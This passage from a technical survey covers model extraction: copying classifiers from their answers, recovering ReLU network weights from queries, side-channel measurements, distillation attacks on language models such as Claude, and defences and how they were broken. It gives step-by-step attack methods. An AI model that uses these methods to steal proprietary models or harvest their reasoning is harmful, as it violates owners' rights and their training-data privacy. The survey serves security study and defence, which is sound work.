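An attacker outside a federated project receives neither weights nor updates, but can often query the finished model and build a substitute from its answers. The attacker can then inspect every weight in the substitute, but what those weights reveal about the target depends on what the attacker copied.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

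Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish three goals:

- Task accuracy: the copy gives correct answers on the task.
- Fidelity: the copy gives the same answers as the target on some chosen kind of input, including the target's mistakes.
- Functional equivalence: the copy gives the same output as the target on every possible input.

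Suppose a target model classifies 90 of 100 test records correctly. A copy that classifies all 100 correctly is more accurate than the target, but its fidelity is 90%, because its answers differ from the target's on the ten records the target got wrong. A copy that matches the target's answer on every test record has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, but its answers may still differ from the target's on records outside the test set.

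An attacker who wants a free replacement for a paid service needs an accurate copy, while one who wants to study the target needs fidelity, meaning a copy whose outputs match the target's. Jagielski and colleagues measure fidelity by comparing only labels, although they note that membership inference works better when the copy also closely matches the target's confidence.

Exact extraction, meaning recovery of the same weights, is impossible from a model's outputs alone for many networks. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. So does reordering the neurons in a layer along with their weights. Even attacks that solve for the weights directly can at best find one of the many sets of weights that produce identical outputs.

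Functional equivalence can also be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that output zero except on a tiny fraction of inputs, which an attacker has to find by trial and error. With 30 hidden neurons and 256 possible values per input, this takes about 10²⁴ queries in the worst case.

### Realistic inputs and uniform inputs

Tramèr and colleagues use two measures of how far a copy f̂ departs from its target f:

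R_test = (1/|D|) × Σ d(f(x), f̂(x)), summed over the records x in a test set D

R_unif = (1/|U|) × Σ d(f(x), f̂(x)), summed over a set U of inputs drawn uniformly from all possible inputs

Here d is 0 if the two labels agree and 1 if they differ, so the fidelity on realistic inputs is 1 − R_test. R_unif estimates the share of the whole input space on which the models disagree. For confidence scores instead of labels, d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities.

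A copy trained on photographs may match its target well on photographs but badly on pictures drawn uniformly at random, which look like coloured static. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a classifier for small pictures of clothing and measured how often they agreed. Agreement was 93.4% on test pictures but 60.2% on uniform inputs. When the copies used the target's starting weights and order of training records, agreement rose only to 93.7% and 65.7%, because graphics processors add small random differences.

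High fidelity on realistic inputs can also arise without copying, since two good models often give the same correct answer. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier with 193 million weights, trained on a billion Instagram photographs. A network trained on the target's answers to about 1.3 million public photographs reached a fidelity of 96.2%, by a measure based on each model's top five labels. The same network trained on the photographs' public labels, without querying the target, reached 95.1%. Fidelity figures mean little without such a baseline, and most of the studies below don't give one.

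### Learning from the target's answers

Most learned attacks follow a loop that *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) describes. The attacker queries the target to label a small set of inputs, trains a copy on them, finds or creates new inputs, queries the target again, and continues until the query budget runs out. These attacks differ mainly in how they choose the new inputs.

The best inputs to query are usually those the copy classifies with low confidence. Suppose the target labels a blood reading "high" above a secret threshold between 0 and 16. The attacker is least certain about the label in the middle of that range, so they query 8. If the answer is "low", they query 12, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten queries narrow it to a width of about 0.016. Ten random readings would leave a range between 2 and 3 wide on average.

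Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, extend this idea to images and text. Their attack needs only labels from the target, and it draws its queries from a public dataset that differs from the private training data:

1. The attacker sends a random selection of public inputs to the target and trains a first copy on the labels.
2. It runs the copy on the remaining public inputs and keeps those with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, where the p are the copy's probabilities for each label. With two labels, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 split has 0.33.
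3. It groups these inputs by how their entropy responds to small changes in the input, and keeps those closest to the centres of the groups. This avoids spending queries on near-duplicates.
4. It finds the earlier queries on which the copy still differs most from the target, and keeps the new candidates closest to them. The attacker can't measure the mismatch on the candidates themselves without querying them.
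5. It sends the remaining candidates to the target, trains the copy further on all the labels so far, and returns to step 2.

The attacker runs the filtering on its own copy, so this uses no queries. In the experiments, steps 3 and 4 each kept 80% of their candidates, so 100 uncertain inputs led to 64 queries.

| Target | Copy | Source of queries | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy with Marich | Copy's accuracy with random queries |
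|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (digits) | Logistic regression | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 90.8% | 74.0% | 46.9% |
| Logistic regression (digits) | Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 photographs | 959 | 90.8% | 81.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet (CIFAR-10) | Simple image network | ImageNet photographs | 8,429 | 91.8% | 56.1% | 40.7% |
| ResNet (CIFAR-10) | Pretrained ResNet-18 | ImageNet photographs | 8,429 | 91.8% | 71.7% | 70.5% |

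Choosing by entropy alone gave 49.4% in the first of these tests, barely better than random, so the other steps seem to matter more. With the pretrained ResNet-18, careful selection hardly helped. Karmakar and Basu also copied a news article classifier built on BERT, a language model. The target was right 98.6% of the time and the copy 85% to 87%. The paper is inconsistent about the number of queries, giving both 474 and 1,070.

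Karmakar and Basu describe their goal as distributional equivalence, meaning that the copy and the target give the same distribution of answers. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and found it two to four times smaller with their method of choosing queries than with others. The copies are still far from equivalent to their targets. If the target is right on 90.8% of digits and the copy on 74.0%, they must disagree on at least 16.8%, so fidelity cannot exceed 83.2%. For the simple image network that copied the ResNet, the same calculation gives a limit of 64.3%.

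The weights of the logistic regression copies were also much closer to the target's than those of copies made with other selection methods. For deeper networks, the comparison covered only the last layer, and another method came closer for one of these networks. The same neuron may also serve different purposes in two networks that start from different random weights, so comparing their weights one by one means little.

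### Query budgets and detection

Price is unlikely to stop an attack of this size. Tramèr and colleagues report that in 2016 Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries to a customer's model. At that rate, Marich's 8,429 queries would have cost about $4. By contrast, Karmakar and Basu estimate that attacks starting from random noise need almost a million queries before they generate sensible pictures.

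Services can look for accounts that send very many queries or strange ones. Marich sends relatively few, and each is an ordinary picture or text, so it should be harder to detect. An owner can instead add noise to the model's answers. On the digit classifier, strong noise (ε = 0.25) made the copies much less accurate, but weaker noise (ε = 8) reduced accuracy by around 10% when the queries were letters and by almost nothing when they were photographs. Training the target with differential privacy reduced the copy's accuracy by only 2.3% to 7.4%, as expected, because this protects individual records rather than the model's overall behaviour.

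### Scores, architecture and a public starting point

Confidence scores give an attacker more information per query than labels do. In the hospital model, an attacker can calculate from a score of 0.62 that the weighted sum is about 0.5, but can tell from the label only that the sum is positive. Tramèr and colleagues matched several types of model on more than 99% of the input space using labels alone, but needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that solve equations using the scores. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) also reports that attacks produce better copies when they use scores, both for its own attack and for earlier ones.

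Copying a model from its scores doesn't always work better than copying it from its labels alone. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes an attack on a medical image classifier with 85.7% accuracy, in which the attacker queried it with images very different from its training data. In the paper's results table, the copy reached 34.7% with scores and 36.3% with labels. The main text gives higher figures for both, with labels still ahead. Scores on images so unlike the training data may reveal little about how the target classifies medical images.

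The copy's architecture matters mainly when it is too simple to reproduce the target's decision boundary. With about 5,000 queries, Karmakar and Basu copied a logistic regression model slightly better with a small image network (85.4% accuracy) than with another logistic regression (82.4%). When the image network was the target, a logistic regression copy reached only 57.8%, while a copy with the same architecture as the target reached 91.6%. (The column headings in their table appear to be swapped, so these figures follow their written description.)

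Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, show that a strong public model can be more useful to an attacker than knowing the target's architecture. In their tests on CIFAR-10 photographs with 5,000 label-only queries, a ResNet-18 copy agreed with a ResNet-18 target on 69.4% of test pictures, while a much larger pretrained vision transformer, ViT-L/16, agreed on 73.2%. The transformer was more accurate than the target (83.0% against 80.7%) but still disagreed with it on more than a quarter of the pictures.

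When the target was itself based on ViT-L/16, agreement rose to 94.3%. Raj and Varma conclude that classifiers built on large pretrained models are easier to steal. On CIFAR-10, however, much of the difference seems to come from the targets' accuracy, since accurate models have less room to disagree. The owner had trained only the last layer of these targets on CIFAR-10. When the owner trained all the layers, a ResNet-34 target's accuracy rose from 82.0% to 97.4%, and its agreement with the ViT-L/16 copy rose from 77.9% to 94.0%. The transformer targets then no longer had higher agreement on this dataset, although they still did on a harder set of indoor scenes.

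The 94.3% case is also unusual because the attacker had most of the target's weights. Both models kept the same public pretrained layers and differed only in the last layer. But that layer was the only one trained on the owner's data, and the attacker had to infer it from the target's outputs.

Ahamed, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack*, measured how many queries an attacker saves by starting from a pretrained model. Their target was a ResNet that five participants had trained on CIFAR-10 by federated learning. With 5,000 queries, a copy trained from scratch reached 52.7% fidelity, while a pretrained copy reached 68.3%. The copy trained from scratch needed 25,000 queries to reach 68.2%.

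The attackers had favourable conditions, because their queries came from the half of the dataset that the target's owners hadn't used. Ahamed and colleagues say their best copy, with an accuracy of 76.1%, nearly matched its target. But that target's accuracy is 82.4% in their results, so they appear to have compared the copy with the wrong model.

### The same boundary with different confidences

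Even matching every label leaves much about the target undetermined. For example, logistic regression model A might have weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0.5, while model B has weights (4, −2) and a bias of 1. B's weighted sum is always twice A's, so the two sums have the same sign. The models therefore share a decision boundary and give the same label on every input, which makes both R_test and R_unif zero.

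Now consider a record with measurements (1, 0) and a true label of 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2.5 | 5 |
| Probability of label 1 | 0.924 | 0.993 |
| Loss | 0.079 | 0.007 |
| Gradient | (−0.076, 0, −0.076) | (−0.007, 0, −0.007) |
| Verdict if a loss below 0.05 means "member" | Non-member | Member |

If A is the target and B is the copy, a membership test classifies a record as a member when run on B but as a non-member when run on A. The record's gradient is about 11 times larger in A, so a test that looks for small gradients could also wrongly classify the record as a member when run on B.

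In logistic regression, a copy with the same decision boundary as the target has the same weights and bias up to a single positive factor, so it ranks records by loss in the same order. An attacker who could adjust the loss threshold, perhaps using some known members, would get the same membership verdicts from both models. The target's confidence score for one record off the boundary would be enough to determine the factor.

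Deep networks have no such single factor. The target network can be far more confident than its copy in one part of the input space and less confident in another, even if the two assign the same label to every input. Most membership attacks use the target's confidence on particular records. If the copy agrees with the target only on realistic inputs, their decision boundaries may also differ elsewhere.

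A substitute that matched all of the target's confidence scores would have the same losses, but not necessarily the same gradients. For example, a network with one hidden neuron and the output v × ReLU(w × x) gives the same output for every input whether w = 1 and v = 2 or w = 4 and v = 0.5. An input of 3 gives 6 in both cases. If the loss changes at rate e as the output increases, the gradient for (w, v) at that input is (6e, 3e) with the first pair of weights and (1.5e, 12e) with the second.

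White-box attacks that use the target's gradients need more than a copy with the same outputs. A copy that matches only the decision boundary gives the attacker even less, because it doesn't reveal the target's weights or confidences, and the attacker can't compute the target's gradients without them.

### Distillation of language models

Attackers can also imitate a language model that answers in free text, even though it has no simple decision boundary between a few labels. They collect its answers to many prompts and train another model to produce similar text. This is called distillation, and AI companies also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

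In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying from its model Claude. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. The prompts concentrated on coding, software tool use and step-by-step reasoning. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which provides training material that the answer alone doesn't. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

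In September, three US security agencies detailed their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They say six companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

These reports describe the copying of behaviour. Anthropic refers to capabilities, and the agencies refer to "functionalities and capabilities". Neither claims that distillation reproduced a model's weights, and there is no reason to expect it to. The copier trains its own model until that model's text resembles the target's. The copier's model usually has a different architecture and different earlier training, and many different sets of weights could produce that text.

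The published tests of such copies also measure accuracy rather than fidelity. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports Anthropic's finding that a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, while a model trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%. Two models with the same score may still solve different tasks and assign very different probabilities to the same text.

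To detect copying on this scale, Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts, coordinated accounts and a focus on a few valuable skills. The copiers try to avoid detection by spreading their traffic, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its prompts with those of ordinary customers. Across all 24,000 accounts, the exchanges Anthropic counted averaged fewer than 700 per account. An attack on a small classifier would be even easier to hide, since Marich's 8,429 queries would average less than one per account.

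Companies have since concentrated on protecting the model's reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had reduced the data copiers harvest by around 90% to 99%. 许 describes some of these methods, including restrictions on who can read the reasoning and classifiers that block attempts to extract it, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

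Hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective, but customers still need the answers, and anyone copying the model can train on those too. The 71.8% score shows that a model can learn a lot even from summarised reasoning.

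## Recovering the exact weights from queries

An attacker can sometimes calculate the target model's weights instead of imitating the model, by treating each answer as an equation in which the weights are the unknowns. This is easy for a logistic regression. For deep networks, researchers have managed it only with small models, and usually under conditions that favour the attacker.

### Solving for a logistic regression

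The log-odds of a logistic regression's score equal the weighted sum inside the model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

Each score gives one linear equation in the model's weights and bias. A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 scores on suitable inputs are enough to find them all.

Model A from the earlier comparison of two models with the same decision boundary has weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know these values sends three queries.

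| Query | Score | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5, so w₂ = −1 |

The scores also distinguish model A from model B, which gives the same labels. Rounding the scores to three decimals changes the solution only slightly, to weights of (2.000, −0.996) and a bias of 0.498.

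Tramèr and colleagues tested this kind of attack in 2016 on models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services, Amazon's and BigML's. They needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to extract a logistic regression for handwritten digits from Amazon's service, and 1,485 queries and 149 seconds for another trained on the Adult dataset. The BigML models were decision trees, which have no weights to solve for, so the attack used the confidence score as a near-unique marker for each path through the tree. If changing one feature changed the score, the query had moved to a different path. This took 1,150 queries for a tree trained on credit records and 4,013 for one trained on a survey about steak. All four copies matched their targets on every input tested.

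The same calculation works on the last layer of a larger model if the attacker knows that layer's inputs. *HE-OFT* (2026), which describes a system for fine-tuning models on encrypted data, considers a linear final layer whose inputs the user computes. An attacker could solve for that layer's weights with 769 queries if the server returned raw outputs, compared with 12,000 to 200,000 if it returned only labels.

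### Finding the creases in a ReLU network

A deep network with ReLU activations consists of linear pieces. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output changes at a constant rate in each direction. Where a neuron's sum passes through zero, the rate changes abruptly, which leaves a crease in the function. Consider a small network with two neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 × ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

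An attacker who crosses the crease at (2, 1) finds that the output's slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ change from (1, −1) to (4, 5), a difference of (3, 6). The second neuron is on at both places, so its contribution cancels, and (3, 6) is three times the first neuron's weights of (1, 2). The first neuron's sum is zero at (2, 1), so its bias on the same scale must be −(3 × 2 + 6 × 1) = −12, which is three times its actual bias of −4.

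The attacker cannot tell from the crease which side has the neuron switched on. A neuron with weights (−1, −2) and a bias of 4 would leave a crease in the same place with the same change in slope. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the sign. The attacker nudges the input in a direction that changes this neuron's sum much more than its neighbours' sums. The ReLU blocks that change when the neuron is off, so the output should usually move more on the side where the neuron is on. The attacker repeats this at many points and takes the majority result, but the method commonly gets the signs of some neurons wrong.

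Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any query, which are the inputs to the second layer. In the input space, the second layer's creases bend wherever they cross a first-layer crease, but they are straight in terms of the first layer's outputs. The attacker recovers the remaining hidden layers one at a time in the same way. The final layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can find its weights by solving linear equations, as in logistic regression.

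An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes, but can trace the decision boundary, which bends where it crosses a crease:

1. The attacker finds two inputs with different labels and keeps halving the line between them until it reaches a point on the boundary.
2. They follow the boundary until it bends, and measure its direction on both sides of the bend.
3. They collect many such bends and group those that seem to come from the same neuron.
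4. They find the flat surface that contains all the bends in a group. The direction perpendicular to it gives the neuron's weights, up to scale and sign.

*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) proves that two suitable bends can be enough to recover a first-layer neuron in a network with at least three inputs. In practice, the attacker needs many more because measurements are imprecise and the attacker doesn't know which neuron caused which bend.

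### Why the order and scale of neurons stay unknown

An attacker can't recover the neurons' order or scale from queries, because neither affects the outputs. In the two-neuron example, weights of (1, 2), a bias of −4 and an outgoing weight of 3 have exactly the same effect as weights of (3, 6), a bias of −12 and an outgoing weight of 1. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) points out that neurons in the output layer can't be rescaled this way, because no later layer can compensate.

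Labels leave more about the weights undetermined than confidence scores do. Multiplying all the raw outputs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which is highest, so the label stays the same. Adding doesn't change the confidence scores either, but multiplying does, and models A and B differ by exactly such a multiplication.

For a white-box attack, a copy that is exact except for the order and scale of its neurons is almost as good as the original. It produces the same outputs, and therefore the same loss on every record. Reordering the neurons only reorders the gradient's entries. Rescaling them, as in the earlier one-neuron example, multiplies each entry by a factor that is the same for every record. An attacker who trains a membership classifier on the copy's gradients loses nothing, because the classifier can adapt to these fixed factors. An attacker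 who uses only the gradient's total length would give some neurons too much influence and others too little, and might rank a few records differently.

### Dropping assumptions since 2020

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the weights like the secret key of a cipher. They recovered ReLU networks with several hidden layers by using creases, the inputs at which a neuron switches on or off. Their attack relied on the strong assumptions that the attacker knows the architecture and sees the raw outputs, which are the numbers the model computes before converting them into probabilities. In networks whose layers widen, the attacker also had to find the neurons' signs by trying combinations, and each extra neuron doubles the number of combinations.

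In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues used the nudging method to reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial for many networks. Polynomial running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size.

Real services are more likely to return probabilities than raw outputs. Chen, Dong and colleagues extended exact recovery to this case, even when the service gives probabilities only for the top few labels. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between the two raw outputs, which also consists of linear pieces. They demonstrated the attack on networks that use PReLU, an activation function that shrinks negative sums instead of replacing them with zero.

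*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) showed that an attacker can recover a model's exact weights even when the model returns only labels, but that doing so takes exponential time. Returning only labels had seemed to be a reliable defence, and Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had written that it would easily break their own attack. Later in 2024, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, which gave a method based on bends in the decision boundary and argued that it runs in polynomial time.

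In September 2026, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, removed the need to know the architecture of convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. A neuron in a convolutional layer looks at only a small patch of the picture, and all the neurons in a channel apply the same small table of weights, called a kernel, to different patches. The weights that the attacker recovers are therefore zero outside the patch, and the pattern of zeros reveals the design:

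- The size of the non-zero patch gives the size of the kernel.
- The smallest distance between patches gives the stride, which is how far the kernel moves each time.
- Patches cut off at the picture's edge show that the layer pads its input with zeros.
- The number of different kernels gives the number of channels.

This works whether the attacker sees raw outputs or labels, and it needs no queries beyond those used to recover the weights. Earlier work had already shown how to find the number of neurons in each layer of a fully connected network.

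### How large the recovered networks are

The 2024 label-only attack was mostly a proof of concept. Its experiments used white-box access to find the bends and identify which neuron caused each one, according to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Without that access, grouping the bends by neuron was impractically slow. Chen, Tang and colleagues estimate that the original method would take 847 hours to group 2,000 bends, while their own takes about a minute.

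In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out what they describe as the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks without any inside information. A revised version of the 2024 paper had demonstrated such an extraction, but on a model with artificially constructed weights.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Target | Queries | What it recovered |
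|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Raw outputs | Two convolutional layers and a final layer | 1.5 million | Architecture and weights |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Labels | LeNet-5, a small image network | 2.1 billion | Both convolutional layers |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Labels | Four hidden layers of 64 neurons | 4.9 billion for the third layer | Two layers and 26 neurons of the third, without signs |
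| Ito and colleagues | Labels | Four hidden layers of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion | Every neuron that switched on more than rarely |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | Six hidden layers of 16 neurons | 106 billion | Every neuron that switched on more than rarely |

Ito and colleagues attacked networks that classified small pictures of digits or clothing and had only about 14,000 weights each. At Google's minimum price in 2016, 106 billion queries would cost about $53 million, while copying an image classifier's behaviour with Marich would cost about $4.

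The copies chose the same label as their targets on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs. The direction of every recovered hidden neuron was also almost identical to the true one, which is better evidence that the attack had found the actual weights, because a copy can agree with its target on labels without matching its neurons. Biswas and colleagues combined partial extraction with ordinary training on the target's labels, and their copies of very small networks agreed with the targets on 98.9% to 99.9% of held-out inputs. They disclose that they used the targets' weights to find the signs. When they stopped doing so, the signs became less accurate, but agreement stayed high. On two networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, agreement was only 56% and 58%, even with privileged access to the targets.

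### Whether label-only extraction is really polynomial

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues' claim that their attack is polynomial depends on finding creases for every neuron. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue that finding them all becomes unrealistic in deep networks. A neuron that is on for every input leaves no crease. It still affects the output, so missing it causes errors in the next layer and can stop the attack.

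In 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per layer, trained on the same two kinds of pictures, the neurons that switched on or off least often for random inputs did so exponentially less often with depth. An attacker who has to wait for every neuron to switch would therefore need exponentially many queries, and would never recover a neuron that is always on.

A ReLU that is always on passes its input through unchanged, so the neuron's weights combine with those of the neurons it feeds. The attacker can estimate the combined weights from the next layer's creases. The copy then gives the same outputs as the target as long as the always-on neurons stay on.

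The later demonstration by Ito and colleagues doesn't settle the dispute, because none of its networks had neurons that were always on. The deeper networks needed 20 times as many queries as the shallower ones, mainly because the researchers chose to collect 20 times as many bends. Two depths are also too few to distinguish polynomial from exponential growth. The objection is convincing for the original method on deep networks, and nobody has yet tested the remedy on a complete label-only extraction of a network as deep as 20 layers.

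### Precision and physical measurements

Attacks based on creases need precise outputs, and most of them assume that the model calculates with 64-bit numbers. Deployed models often use 16 bits. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so a small step that should raise an output from 10 to 10.001 would leave it at 10, and the attacker would measure a slope of zero. Abad and colleagues reduced the problem by combining measurements from all of a model's outputs instead of just one. This helped most with 32-bit numbers. At lower precision, it becomes hard to tell whether a step has stayed within one linear piece, and some of their refinements can make the estimates worse.

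These attacks also assume that the attacker can send any numbers as input. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with whole-number pixel values, would make it much harder to locate a crease exactly.

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues say that query attacks don't carry over to the larger 16-bit image networks they examined, partly because of the networks' precision and size. They instead studied an attacker who has physical access to a device, such as a camera or drone, and measures its power consumption as it runs the model. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how the power should vary between inputs, and keeps the guess that best fits the recordings.

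The recordings, or traces, were simulated. In the ideal version, the attacker could see without noise how many bits changed each time the processor updated a running sum. Fewer than ten such traces are enough to recover the key of AES, a standard cipher. But for an image network with eight layers and about 550,000 weights, 150,000 traces still left some weights wrong.

Rounding can make neighbouring candidates for a weight impossible to tell apart, because candidates that give the same rounded sum also give the same power reading. The data also becomes less varied as it passes through the network, so the attacker has fewer different values to compare in deeper layers. Earlier experiments often avoided these problems by attacking only the first layers or by using random weights, which behave differently from trained ones.

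An approximate copy was much easier to get. With 5,000 noise-free traces, the eight-layer copy matched the target's accuracy of about 84%. VGG-11, with 11 layers and 9.7 million weights, took about 20,000 traces. ResNet-18, with 21 layers and 11 million weights, could not be copied even with 200,000 traces, which cost over $5,000 in computing. Many errors in the approximate copies replace a value with a neighbouring one, so they might barely affect a white-box privacy attack, but Qaiss and colleagues did not test this.

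Noise greatly weakens the attack. Qaiss and colleagues set the noise to match the results of BarraCUDA, an earlier physical attack on a graphics processor, and simulated 12.24 million traces from a trained EfficientNet-B0. The attack recovered exactly 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.7% of the second layer's, so current methods cannot fully recover the weights of a model like this from real measurements. They also mention a hybrid attack by Coqueret and colleagues, who use electromagnetic measurements only to detect whether individual ReLUs are on, then calculate the weights with query-based methods.

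### Defences and how attackers got around them

Rounding the outputs hides the tiny differences that the original attacks measure. An attacker can compensate by taking larger steps between queries. If a service rounds to four decimals, the rounding can change the difference between two outputs by up to 0.0001. This distorts the measured slope by up to 0.01 over a step of 0.01, but by only about 0.0003 over a step of 0.3. The attacker can't increase the step indefinitely, because it might cross another crease, where the slope changes.

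*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) tested whether larger steps between queries could overcome the rounding of outputs. The target was a component of language models that used GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that curves where ReLU bends sharply, and the attack measured that curvature. With outputs rounded to four decimals and a step of 0.01, none of the recovered weight directions reached the paper's threshold of 0.90 for a match. With a step of 0.30, 87% did. Adding a small amount of random noise instead of rounding gave almost the same results.

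*HE-OFT* cites a theorem showing that deliberately giving some wrong answers is a weak defence for a service that returns only labels. If the service answers wrongly with probability ρ, below one half, the number of queries needed for extraction grows by at most a factor of 8/(1 − 2ρ)² times a logarithmic term. With a quarter of the answers wrong, the first factor is 32, which is a small obstacle for the attacker, but that many wrong answers would ruin the service for everyone else.

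Train to Defend, which Kurian and Aysu presented in 2025, changes the model instead of its answers. During training, it adds a penalty for differences between the weights of selected pairs of neurons:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² over the selected pairs)

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Neurons with similar weights should switch on and off together, so the change in slope at a crease should reflect a mix of their weights. Protecting just the first layer can be enough, because attackers must recover it before they can recover the others. Kurian and Aysu reported that existing attacks failed to extract the protected models within 48 hours.

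Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke this defence in November with *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*. They found that similar neurons needn't switch together when the attacker takes small enough steps. The defence had mainly worked by causing errors in the step of the attack that groups measurements by neuron. The old grouping rule assigned two measurements to the same neuron if enough of their weight ratios agreed. It could merge a neuron with weights (1, 2, 3, 4) and one with weights (1, 2, 3, 9), since three of the four values match. The new rule fits a single scale to all the weights, checks how well they match overall, and compares the biases on the same scale.

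This change raised recovery of the protected layer's weights, up to scale and sign, from 0% to 100% in all six networks tested. The networks were small and trained on handwritten digits, and the attacker saw raw outputs. Kurian and Aysu's 48-hour test had covered only existing attacks, not slight modifications of them.

Limiting queries looks more promising than any of these defences, at least against label-only extraction, because that attack uses billions of unnatural inputs, which should be easy to notice. A service that processes encrypted queries can still count them, though it can't inspect them for suspicious patterns.

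### One layer of a production language model

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final projection layer of production language models. This layer turns the model's last hidden state into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the hidden state has numbers, so the lists of scores can vary in only as many independent directions as the hidden state has numbers. An attacker who collects enough complete lists can work out these directions, and from them the hidden state's size and the layer itself up to a linear change of coordinates. This recovery is less exact than one that leaves only the order and scale of the neurons undetermined, as in a ReLU network.

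The attack did not recover the other layers, which contain most of what such a model has learned. According to *HE-OFT*, providers have since made the attack harder by withdrawing some of the detailed outputs it used.

No attack seems to have gone much further. Liu and colleagues and Chen, Tang and colleagues gave histories of exact extraction in 2026. These cover fully connected and convolutional networks and include no complete recovery of a language model. The curvature attack targets a component found in language models, but the attacker receives that component's own outputs, which a commercial service doesn't provide.

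## Whether a privacy attack on a copy exposes the original's training data

Extraction gives an outsider a set of weights to inspect, but they are the copy's weights. The usual argument that this threatens the original's training data has three steps:

1. The attacker builds a copy that answers like the target.
2. The attacker has the copy's weights, so white-box attacks work on the copy.
3. White-box attacks on the copy therefore reveal the target's training data.

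The first step is often only partly true. For example, some of the copies that Karmakar and Basu made with Marich must have disagreed with their targets on many test records.

A white-box attack on a copy can reveal the copy's training data, but that doesn't show that it exposes the original's. A white-box membership attack looks for traces that training left in the weights, and the copy was trained on the attacker's own queries, labelled with the target's answers. If a record's gradient is unusually small in the copy, the most likely explanation is that the record was one of those queries, and the attacker already knows which records they sent. The Inverse Hessian Attack has the same problem, because the copy's weights were fitted to the attacker's queries.

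A privacy attack on a copy exposes the original's training data only if the training records affected the original's answers to the queries used to build the copy, and enough of that effect survives in the copy for the attack to detect. This can happen, depending on the record, the model and the queries.

### A copy cannot contain more than the answers

Let D be the target's training set, W its weights, A its answers to the attacker's queries, and C the copy. The training set can influence the copy only along one path:

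D → W → A → C

A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, says that information about D can only shrink along such a path:

I(D; C) ≤ I(D; A) ≤ I(D; W)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero if the two are independent.

The same limit holds for attacks. No membership test on a copy can outperform the best test on the original's answers, because an attacker who has only those answers can build the copy from them and run the test on it.

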